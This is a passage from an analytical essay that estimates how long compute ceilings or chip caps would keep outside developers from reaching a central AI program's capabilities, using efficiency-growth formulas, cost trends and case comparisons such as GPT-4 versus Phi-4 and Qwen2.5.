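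Losing the best teacher models may also matter less than expected. Lambert reports that the teams behind the leading fully open reasoning data sets have had great difficulty switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

The remaining teachers would also be close to the frontier. SCSP gives Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the difference is about four months of progress. If American laboratories had closed their work at that point, outsiders would still have had Kimi K3, a teacher almost as good as the model they were trying to match. They could also have run it as it was.

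Distillation from an old teacher model gets less useful as newer models gain skills that the teacher can't demonstrate. Outsiders could still improve on the teacher with their own reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from internal versions of Opus.

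Foreign laboratories might also keep releasing new models. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Chinese laboratories build on one another's published methods, which spreads improvements faster than Silicon Valley gossip does. Secrecy in an American program would not directly affect this. However, companies often change their minds about openness. Ho notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta retreated from its commitment to open models, while Baidu began releasing weights after the success of R1. A Chinese government that saw the American program as a threat might well tell its own laboratories to stop publishing.

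### Copying a method from a few hints

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a method without seeing the model or a full description of how it works. One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. For months, people outside the company knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The papers describing the two systems came out on the same day in July 2021.

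RoseTTAFold was a good copy of AlphaFold 2 but less accurate, scoring 80.3% against 90.2% on one measure from a prediction contest. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, but he thinks AlphaFold 2 was probably still more efficient.

Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model, and several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth as much training compute as o1, although the figure for o1 is little better than a guess. Ho has also heard informally that Anthropic reproduced the basic method about two weeks after the announcement.

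In both cases outsiders knew the method worked because they had seen the results. With o1, they could also use the model. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after someone proved it possible. A central program that announced nothing would remove this advantage. Outsiders would have to decide which of many ideas to invest heavily in without knowing that any had succeeded. A program that kept its methods secret but sold products built on them would reveal much more.

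Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute even in the present industry. A laboratory that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. He also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. He admits that this isn't directly comparable, and market value is a poor measure of how much compute a copied method saves. His point about delay is more convincing, but it concerns who leads, and an outsider that takes a year to copy a method can still use it to improve.

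Leading programs also learn from outsiders. Their researchers read academic papers, and they can hire people from smaller laboratories. A closed program could keep learning from published work without publishing its own. This would help it stay ahead, but it would not make it harder for outsiders to reach the capabilities it had when it closed.

### What it costs to invent a method

If outsiders had no teachers and nobody to copy, they would depend on their own research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute such research has needed. He listed 36 pre-training methods that went into DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3, including their earlier versions. For each method, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded how fast the hardware was.

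Many of these methods took little compute to develop. All the models in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers trained each one on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one Nvidia H100. FlashAttention, a 2022 method that makes Transformers run faster, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods would have fitted under a cap. He tested two kinds:

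- A cap on total operations, set at the training compute of GPT-2, would have ruled out about half.
- A cap on hardware, set at eight H100 chips, would also have ruled out about half.

Nine of the methods took almost no operations to test. They are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so the researchers could check them without training whole models, although some tests needed many chips. The tests of ZeRO, which spreads a training run's memory over many chips, used hardware about as fast as fifty H100s. A developer with eight chips couldn't have tested it at that scale, but would also have had little use for it.

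Both caps are far stricter than the ceilings people have proposed. Even at a third of its top speed, a machine with eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper about 2,000 times a year. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small models.

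Ho counters that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which have much less compute than the richest companies, spend far more of it on experiments than on final training runs. If finding good methods takes little compute, it seems odd that these companies would use most of theirs to look for them.

The two findings are compatible because Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in each published paper. He left out the failed attempts before it and the later work of checking that the method still helps in large models, so his totals are lower than the compute the researchers used. A laboratory also has to find out which methods work well together, and Gundlach found in experiments that several improvements saved much less in combination than their separate gains would predict. An outsider can invent a method with a few chips, but turning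 dozens of methods into a reliable recipe takes much more compute.

Barnett's count also gives every method equal weight. A cap could slow progress a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the half of methods it rules out includes the most valuable ones or only minor improvements. The Transformer, which accounted for most of the gain in Gundlach's study, was among the methods that needed little compute. This suggests that the most important ideas don't need the most compute, although one example isn't enough to establish that.

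The compute used to develop new methods has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) among methods that used a significant number of operations. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, the same amount that Miotti and Wasil proposed as a ceiling for a single training run. Barnett thinks caps at this level could slow progress. However, researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they need to, so some of this growth probably reflects how many chips they had.

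Under a cap on chips, rather than a ban on large training runs, outsiders also have to divide their chips between finding better methods and using them. An outsider that uses half its chips for experiments can do a final run only half as large as it otherwise could. If efficiency improves 3× a year, this sets it back about eight months. It can avoid some of that delay if other outsiders share their results.

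Ho doubts that laboratories with little compute will out-invent the leaders. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. American companies also pay far more, with early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A central program would start with most of the researchers at these companies. But DeepSeek has also invented important methods, including one that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Of the 17 methods that Barnett cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek itself, although that count may be inflated because companies tend to cite their own work.

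Nobody has measured how fast outsiders would improve without the leaders. The closest evidence is probably the small-scale studies that found gains of about 1.6× to 2.2× a year from public methods and data. Little of that gain came from distillation, and outsiders would also keep improving post-training, which these studies mostly leave out. But some of the public methods came from companies that a central program would absorb. Around 2× a year seems a reasonable, cautious guess for small developers after a closure. Large foreign laboratories that kept sharing their work could improve considerably faster.

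### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and this could speed up outsiders or leave them further behind. Ho calls it a wildcard. A leading company can run more copies of the best models than its competitors, so its lead may grow even if its advantage in chips stays the same. In April 2026, he thought the benefit of using AI for research was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and he expected that to change within a few years.

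Tadepalli asks when AI research by AI systems would accelerate without additional chips or people. In his model, AI systems have to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also do more work per chip on the tasks they can already do. If they only take on more tasks, the same chips have to be spread across more work, and if they only do more work per chip, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research.

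For the efficiency condition, each doubling of research effort has to more than double the work that a chip can do. Tadepalli estimates this return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, both in natural logarithms:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

A value above 1 means that progress accelerates, so the condition only just holds. The corresponding figure for the share of tasks is 3.45, well above 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, which allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, but he warns that this is not the probability that progress will accelerate. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input, and how long a compute ceiling lasts also depends on it. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

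The model has only one developer, but its equations can also be applied to outsiders. The number of chips doesn't appear in either condition, so if AI research can accelerate for a central program, it can accelerate for an outsider with a hundredth of the chips and equally capable models. The outsider would be slower, because the amount of work its AI researchers can do is proportional to its number of chips. If efficiency grows 2.5× a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, the outsider would need about five years to run as many AI researchers of a given quality as the program could run at the start.

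Extra chips can't fully make up for weaker models, however. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than him. In the model, the most that AI systems can multiply the work of a fixed research staff is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ, which he sets at 0.61, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If an outsider's models can do half of all research tasks, its staff can get at most about 6 times as much done, even with unlimited chips. If the central program's models can do 80%, the limit is about 62 times. A program that kept its best models to itself would deny outsiders much of this benefit, while outsiders who could run a recent open model would still work faster than they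 do without one.

Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments. This omission is serious here because a thousand AI researchers with good ideas still need chips to test them. If experiments are the main constraint, running more AI researchers would help both sides less, and the side with more chips would keep its advantage because it could run more experiments, rather than more researchers.

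A limit on the size of training runs doesn't restrict how many AI systems an outsider can use to do research, whereas under a cap on chips those systems would compete with training for the same hardware. Automated AI research would therefore tend to weaken a limit on training runs sooner than it weakened a cap on chips, so the chip cap would preserve more of the central program's lead.

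## How long a fixed ceiling would hold

A ceiling stops excluding outsiders from a capability once that capability takes no more training compute than the ceiling allows. If the first model with the capability took C₀ FLOP to train and the ceiling is L, the compute gap is C₀/L. At an efficiency rate of g, it closes when g^t = C₀/L, so

t = ln(C₀/L) / ln g.

The table shows how many years a fixed ceiling would hold for three compute gaps and four rates of efficiency improvement. The lowest rate is roughly what small developers get from public pre-training methods, 3× is the older estimate for pre-training, 10× is Ho's best guess for all training compute, and 20× is Scher's best guess for catching up.

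| Gap (C₀/L) | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 14.7 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Doubling the gap adds the same delay whether the gap starts at 10× or 1,000×. The added delay in years is ln 2 / ln g, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. This is about 18 months at 1.6× a year, 8 months at 3×, and under 4 months at 10×. A government that halved its ceiling from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would gain no more time than this.

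The rate g matters much more than C₀. If C₀ is wrong by a factor of three, the estimated lifetime of the ceiling changes by one year at g = 3. But across Ho's 80% interval for g, from 2× to 50×, a hundredfold gap could last from 1.2 to 6.6 years. Using the average rate understates the expected lifetime. If g is equally likely to be 1.6 or 10, the ceiling lasts either 9.8 or 2.0 years, an average of 5.9, but the formula gives only 2.6 years at the average rate of 5.8.

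By the same formula, keeping a capability out of reach for five years requires a gap of g^5, which is 243 at 3× a year and 100,000 at 10×. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Keeping outsiders below GPT-5's level for five years would require a ceiling of about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower rate, slightly less than GPT-3 took in 2020. At the faster rate, the ceiling would be 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a third of what GPT-2 took in 2019.

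### A cap on chips

*The Closing Window* describes an international regime that combines a ban on large training runs with control of the chips themselves. Governments would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers, and smaller clusters would stay in private hands. Suppose the limit is 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might keep them at 40% of that speed. In a year, which has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the cluster delivers

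16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP requires 500 times the compute the ceiling allows. By the formula, the ceiling would keep it out of reach for 5.7 years at g = 3 and 2.7 years at g = 10.

However, the run itself takes a year, so the developer would have its model after 6.7 years at g = 3 or 3.7 years at g = 10. It may finish sooner by waiting longer for better methods and then training for less time. If it waits s years and then trains for d years with the methods known when training starts, it needs d × g^s = 500. The total time, s + d, is shortest when d = 1/ln g. This is about 11 months at g = 3, which saves almost no time, and about 5 months at g = 10, which cuts the total to 3.5 years.

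Outsiders could also pool their chips through distributed training, in which separate clusters train one model over a network. If ten groups did this with no loss of efficiency, they would reach a given capability about two years sooner than one group alone at g = 3, and one year sooner at g = 10. *The Closing Window* treats distributed training as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters.

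The same paper suggests that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Going from 16 H100s to one adds 2.5 years at g = 3 and 1.2 years at g = 10, and a consumer card would take somewhat longer because it is slower. Even starting from 10,000 data-center chips, reaching a single consumer card would not take many years at g = 10.

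*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to inspections. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. To find runs that reach a given capability, inspectors would therefore have to monitor more and more of the world's chips, or a large share of them from the start.

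### A limit set by money

Some outsiders would run out of money before they reached the ceiling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the cost of a capability into two steps. Hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations produce. The yearly gains multiply. If a dollar buys h times as many operations each year, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g × h, so

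t = ln(cost / budget) / (ln g + ln h).

This fits one of their examples fairly well. Training a model to recognize ImageNet images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold fall. The compute needed was halving every nine months, so g was about 2.5, and the performance of AI chips per dollar was doubling about every two years, so h was about 1.4. Together, these rates imply a fall of about 160-fold over four years. In their other example, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost, which was at least $4.6 million. That implies a fall of 3.2× a year from both sources combined.

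Chips have improved at a similar pace since then. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, an outsider with a hundredth of the money needed would wait 3.1 years at g = 3, compared with 4.2 years if chips stopped getting cheaper. Cheaper chips shorten the wait more when software improves slowly, from 9.8 to 5.3 years at g = 1.6 but only from 2.0 to 1.7 years at g = 10.

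A developer under a ceiling written in FLOP is limited by both its budget and the ceiling, so it has to wait until a run fits within both. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler give, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. Suppose a group has $700,000 and the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. At g = 3, the group could afford to match the capability of the 10^26 FLOP run after 3.1 years, but doing so would still take 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling would therefore delay it for about another year.

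Shortages of chips, or of the memory they use, could interrupt the fall in cost. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. It is hard to tell from an average that starts in 2023 whether this has stopped the gains, because progress comes in spurts. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Performance per dollar also depends on which chips a developer can get. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in the last quarter of 2025 bought 2.3 times as much performance as one spent on the older H100 or H200.

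A pause in price-performance gains would lengthen the wait only slightly. If performance per dollar stopped improving for a year and then resumed its old pace, the wait would grow by about three months at g = 3 and two months at g = 10. Doubling chip prices would add less than six months at g = 3.

### A rate that slows in smaller runs

The calculations so far assume that g is the same at every scale, but some methods reduce compute by a larger factor in large runs than in small ones. Suppose the compute needed for a capability starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls 10× a year until it reaches 10^25, then 3× a year. It would reach 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after another 2.1. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would therefore hold for 3.1 years, compared with 2.0 years at a constant 10×.

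With several such stages, the total is the sum of the times for each:

t = ln G₁ / ln g₁ + ln G₂ / ln g₂ + …

where G₁ is the part of the gap that closes at rate g₁, and so on. If the rate fell again, to 1.6× a year below 10^24, a ceiling of 10^23 would last 8.0 years, when a constant 10× would give 3.0. A very low ceiling could be worth much more than the simple formula suggests, because each further tenfold cut would buy more time than the last.

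*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has enough training compute to use them. An outsider with fixed compute would improve for a while, then reach a plateau it could never exceed. But the paper also suggests that a long shortage of compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The size of that effect can't be estimated from past data, because the leading companies have never had to work under such a limit.

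Direct evidence on how g varies with scale is poor. Ho and colleagues used their common scale of capability to compare models from different dates that used about the same amount of compute. If small runs gained less, the yearly improvement should rise with compute. The results were mixed. Improvement was 0.1 to 0.3 units a year for runs between about 4 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and 0.4 to 0.8 units for runs between about 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24, which fits that pattern. But it was only 0.2 to 0.4 units just above 10^25, and one of the groups near 10^23 improved by 1.6 units a year, more than any other. The researchers consider this method unreliable and say they had too little data to test for an effect of scale. A slowdown below 10^25 is plausible, but the figure of 3× is only an illustration.

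### What happened after GPT-4

GPT-4 can be used to test the formula on real models. It was well ahead of its rivals when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and other companies have since had more than three years to match it. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and gives it a score of 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows the first model to reach that score under each of three hypothetical compute ceilings, counting only models that have both a score and a compute estimate.

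| Ceiling (FLOP) | First match | Training compute | Time after GPT-4 | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba), September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 years | 1.9 |
| 10^24 | Phi-4 (Microsoft), December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 years | 5.9 |
| 10^23 | None by late May 2026 | – | More than 3.2 years | Below 5.3 |

In March 2023, the formula with g = 3 would have predicted that the first ceiling would last 8 months and the second 2.8 years. They lasted 18 and 21 months. The first ceiling held longer than predicted although the gap was only twofold, perhaps because other companies needed time to learn how to train a model of that quality. Once they could, a further tenfold cut in compute took only three months. The formula has no term for such a delay, so it may underestimate how long a ceiling holds when the gap is small and a leader has just made a large advance.

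The implied rates are also very sensitive to small differences in score. Alibaba's earlier Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, took only 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 125.7, a quarter of a point below GPT-4, whose score has an uncertainty range of 121.5 to 134. Counting Qwen2-72B as a match for GPT-4 raises the first implied rate from 1.9× to 4.8× a year.

A second version of GPT-4, from June 2023, has the same estimated training compute but scores only 121.8. DeepSeek-V2, trained with about 10^24 FLOP, passed that score in May 2024, which implies a rate of 14× a year since GPT-4's original release. Estimates that start from GPT-4 therefore range from 1.9× to 14× a year. Phi-4's 5.9× is probably the most useful of these, because the reduction in compute is large and the score is clearly above GPT-4's.

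Even that figure depends on the starting date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Counting from then lowers Phi-4's implied rate to 3.8×, although Microsoft must also have finished training Phi-4 before releasing it. A closed program might never release its models, so it would make sense to count from the date it finished training.

Distillation probably helped at least one of the two models in the table. Counting the compute used to generate Phi-4's synthetic training text would have put the model at about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, above the ceiling it appears to fit under. The evidence for Qwen2.5-72B is indirect. Ho and colleagues included the Qwen 2.5 family only in a version of their analysis that allowed distilled models and heavy use of synthetic data. Distillation and heavy use of synthetic data may apply only to the family's smaller models, and Ho and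 colleagues note that companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

In Epoch AI's data, which run to late May 2026, no model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP has matched GPT-4. The closest is Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which scored 117 after 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP in April 2024. If efficiency had improved at a steady 10× a year, a match should have appeared in mid-2025, and at Phi-4's rate it should have appeared around March 2026. This is some evidence that progress slows in small runs. But many small models have no score, and companies now tend to train small models with far more than 10^23 FLOP to save on running costs, so perhaps nobody has seriously tried to match GPT-4 with less.

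### A closer pair and a wasteful leader

The formula is unreliable over short periods, as the more recent comparison between GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5 came out, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Taken at face value, this implies that efficiency improves 170× a year.

There are good reasons to doubt the implied rate of 170× a year. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute "speculative", and if the true figure were a third as large, the rate would fall to 17×. Kimi K2.5 also didn't quite match GPT-5, and Anthropic accuses Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. Calculating a yearly rate from such a short period also magnifies every error, as in the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4. It is safer to conclude that a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, imposed on the day GPT-5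 came out, would have done little to keep well-equipped companies from getting close to GPT-5's performance within six months.

C₀ can also be misleading even when the estimate is right. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 139. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 140 a month earlier with a hundredth of the compute. Anyone who set C₀ from Grok 3 would have thought that a ceiling of 10^25 gave years of protection, but DeepSeek, an outsider, had already beaten Grok 3's score under that ceiling. C₀ should therefore be the least compute that anyone needs for the capability on the day the ceiling begins. If it were the size of the leader's largest run, any compute the leader wasted would make the ceiling look stronger.

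### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an outsider can train as well as the best developers as soon as compute allows. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are a difficult engineering problem and that having the compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model. If a less skilled outsider needs x times as much compute as the best developers to reach the same capability, it waits an extra ln x / ln g years. A group that needs five times as much compute would wait about 18 months longer at g = 3 and 8 months longer at g = 10. If its methods also improve more slowly, it would keep falling further behind.

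If a ban applies to each run separately, a developer whose run fails loses money and time but can try again at the full limit. Under a cap on chips, a failed run also uses up computing time that could have gone to a successful one. A developer that needs two full attempts gets half as much compute for the one that works, which delays the developer as much as using half its chips for experiments would.

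Pilz and his coauthors assume that every developer has enough data. If an outsider has worse data than the leader but can make up for it with more compute, the handicap x accounts for this. But some capabilities may depend on data that outsiders can't get, such as the results of private laboratory experiments. In that case, waiting for better algorithms might not help.

The computing power needed to run the finished model is also missing. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. But long after an outsider had trained the model, a cap on chips could still hold it back from running thousands of copies. This obstacle is shrinking too. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6×, so the same amount of computing power could do nearly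 1.8 times as much of this work.

Most of these omissions make the formula underestimate how long a ceiling would hold back a typical outsider. But a ceiling meant to keep a capability from everyone fails once a single outsider succeeds. If the first group to succeed published its model, everyone else could copy it without training their own. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

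## Why the leader can stay ahead while the ceiling loses force

An outsider that reaches the central program's old level has not necessarily caught up, because the program can apply the same improvements to much larger training runs. Pilz and colleagues write the two steps from money to capability as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts it into operations, and f_a converts those into the model's performance, p.

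As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his coauthors call this the access effect. The performance a given budget can buy also rises each year, which they call the performance effect, and this helps every developer, including the leader. Under a ceiling set in FLOP, an outsider already at the limit gets both effects only from better algorithms.

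Their main example has three developers with very different budgets: a large company, a smaller one and an individual. The large company is the first to reach some dangerous capability. The smaller company reaches it later, followed by the individual, but by then the large company has moved on to something more powerful. They conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread. Specialized biological models may be an exception, since an early version of the protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train.

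### A hundredfold lead

Suppose the central program trains its models with 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling is 10^25, and efficiency improves 10× a year for everyone. The table shows each side's effective compute, which is the FLOP it would need to train equally capable models with the methods available when the ceiling begins.

| Years | Outsider at the ceiling | Program with fixed compute | Program with compute growing 5× a year |
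|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2 | 10^27 | 10^29 | 2.5 × 10^30 |
| 3 | 10^28 | 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^32 |

After two years the outsider matches the program's original model, so the ceiling no longer prevents anyone from building a model that capable. But the program is still 100 times ahead in effective compute, even if it has added no chips. If its compute has grown 5× a year, it is 2,500 times ahead.

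The lead also gets longer in years when the program's compute grows. A capability that the program first reaches T years after the ceiling begins takes outsiders another 2 + 0.7T years to match. A capability it has on the first day stays exclusive for two years, and one it reaches three years later for about four. A fixed ceiling therefore works better against dangers that haven't appeared yet, provided that those dangers require the program's larger runs.

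### How fast the lead could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×). It puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, and most of the remaining growth in compute comes from chips that do more work per dollar.

This growth will be hard to sustain. Part of it came from the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×.

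Leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. If they kept growing at 4× a year and the world at 3×, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world produced chips. Continuing to grow 4× a year would then require more than doubling annual investment, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

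A central program would reach this limit sooner because it would start with a larger share. A program with 40% of the world's AI compute could grow only 2.5× by taking everyone else's. But if the ceiling is fixed, any growth in the program's compute widens its lead. Even at 2.5× growth a year, the current growth rate of quarterly chip sales, its lead in effective compute would be about 16 times as large after three years.

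Secret methods could widen the lead without any new chips. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and a closed program would presumably publish even less. If the program improved 10× a year and outsiders only 2×, the gap would widen fivefold every year. Outsiders would also need 6.6 years to reach the program's original level, rather than the two they would need at 10× a year. Giving the program more chips can't cause this delay, because it doesn't affect what an outsider can do with 10^25 FLOP.

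Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and secret methods using the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Company-specific methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. This suggests that a central program would owe most of its lead to chips, and that secrecy would mostly hurt outsiders trying to get the most from a small training run.

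The frontier figure is probably too high. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the best early model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available, and the best late model is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They say compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two, which would put GPT-4.5 at around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run.

### Whether more compute keeps buying an advantage

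A large lead in compute gives a developer little advantage if performance has stopped improving. Software for reading handwritten digits was more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues note, so a developer with more compute can hardly do better than one with less.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57× a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both start with 10^20 FLOP, and both benefit from chips that improve 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8× a year. The model's loss, its error in predicting text, follows

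L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is effective compute. More compute never removes the 1.7, and each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the rest.

With these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, although the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute. A developer held to a fixed 10^20 FLOP would do worse than the meek developer because it couldn't use cheaper chips to train larger models. By the same equation, its disadvantage relative to the leader would peak at 0.28 and still be 0.16 after ten years.

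The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best cheap-to-run models had moved close to the best models overall. But when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap between small and large models appeared constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that aren't in human text, or to contests decided by a tiny advantage.

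A year later, much of the same group showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers two developers whose compute, C, grows at different exponential rates. It proves that the gap between them always disappears eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without a limit, given fairly mild assumptions, the gap disappears only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C). The scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in line with log C, which is faster, so a leader whose compute kept growing faster would keep pulling further ahead on that scale.

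The same two models can therefore converge on one measure and stay apart on another. If the error rate falls with compute as loss does, halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, so a program with a hundredfold compute lead would make about half as many errors as an outsider. The program's lead is 10 percentage points when the outsider gets 20% of questions wrong, but only 0.1 points when the outsider gets 0.2% wrong. When every step of a task has to succeed, however, halving the error rate lets a model complete tasks about twice as long, and this advantage doesn't shrink as error rates fall. Under the steeper relationship that Whitfill and his coauthors fitted to METR's time horizons, the program could complete tasks about eight times as long as the outsider could.

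Probably no single measure captures what a government cares about. Convergence on exam questions seems plausible to me, but I wouldn't assume it for research or for conflict between AI systems.

### Compute used while a model runs

An outsider can make up for some of the training compute it lacks with run-time compute, the computing power a finished model uses to do a task.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares how many tokens different models needed to score 70% on GPQA. Models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the others needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as using 25 times more run-time compute to save tenfold on training compute, although these token counts imply only about 14 times more. An outsider willing to use that much more run-time compute on each task could get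 a capability one year sooner if algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, or about two years sooner if it improves 3× a year.

Extra run-time compute can make up for less training compute only up to a point. Scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute score higher with the same number. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more. Extra run-time compute may therefore help outsiders least with the hardest tasks.

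Newer models also make better use of additional tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for frontier models. Older models gained less, so the gap between old and new models widened as the limit rose.

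When work requires many copies of a model, run-time compute favors whoever has the most chips. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. But he also notes that longer reasoning makes more models good enough for someone who wants help with a single weapon.

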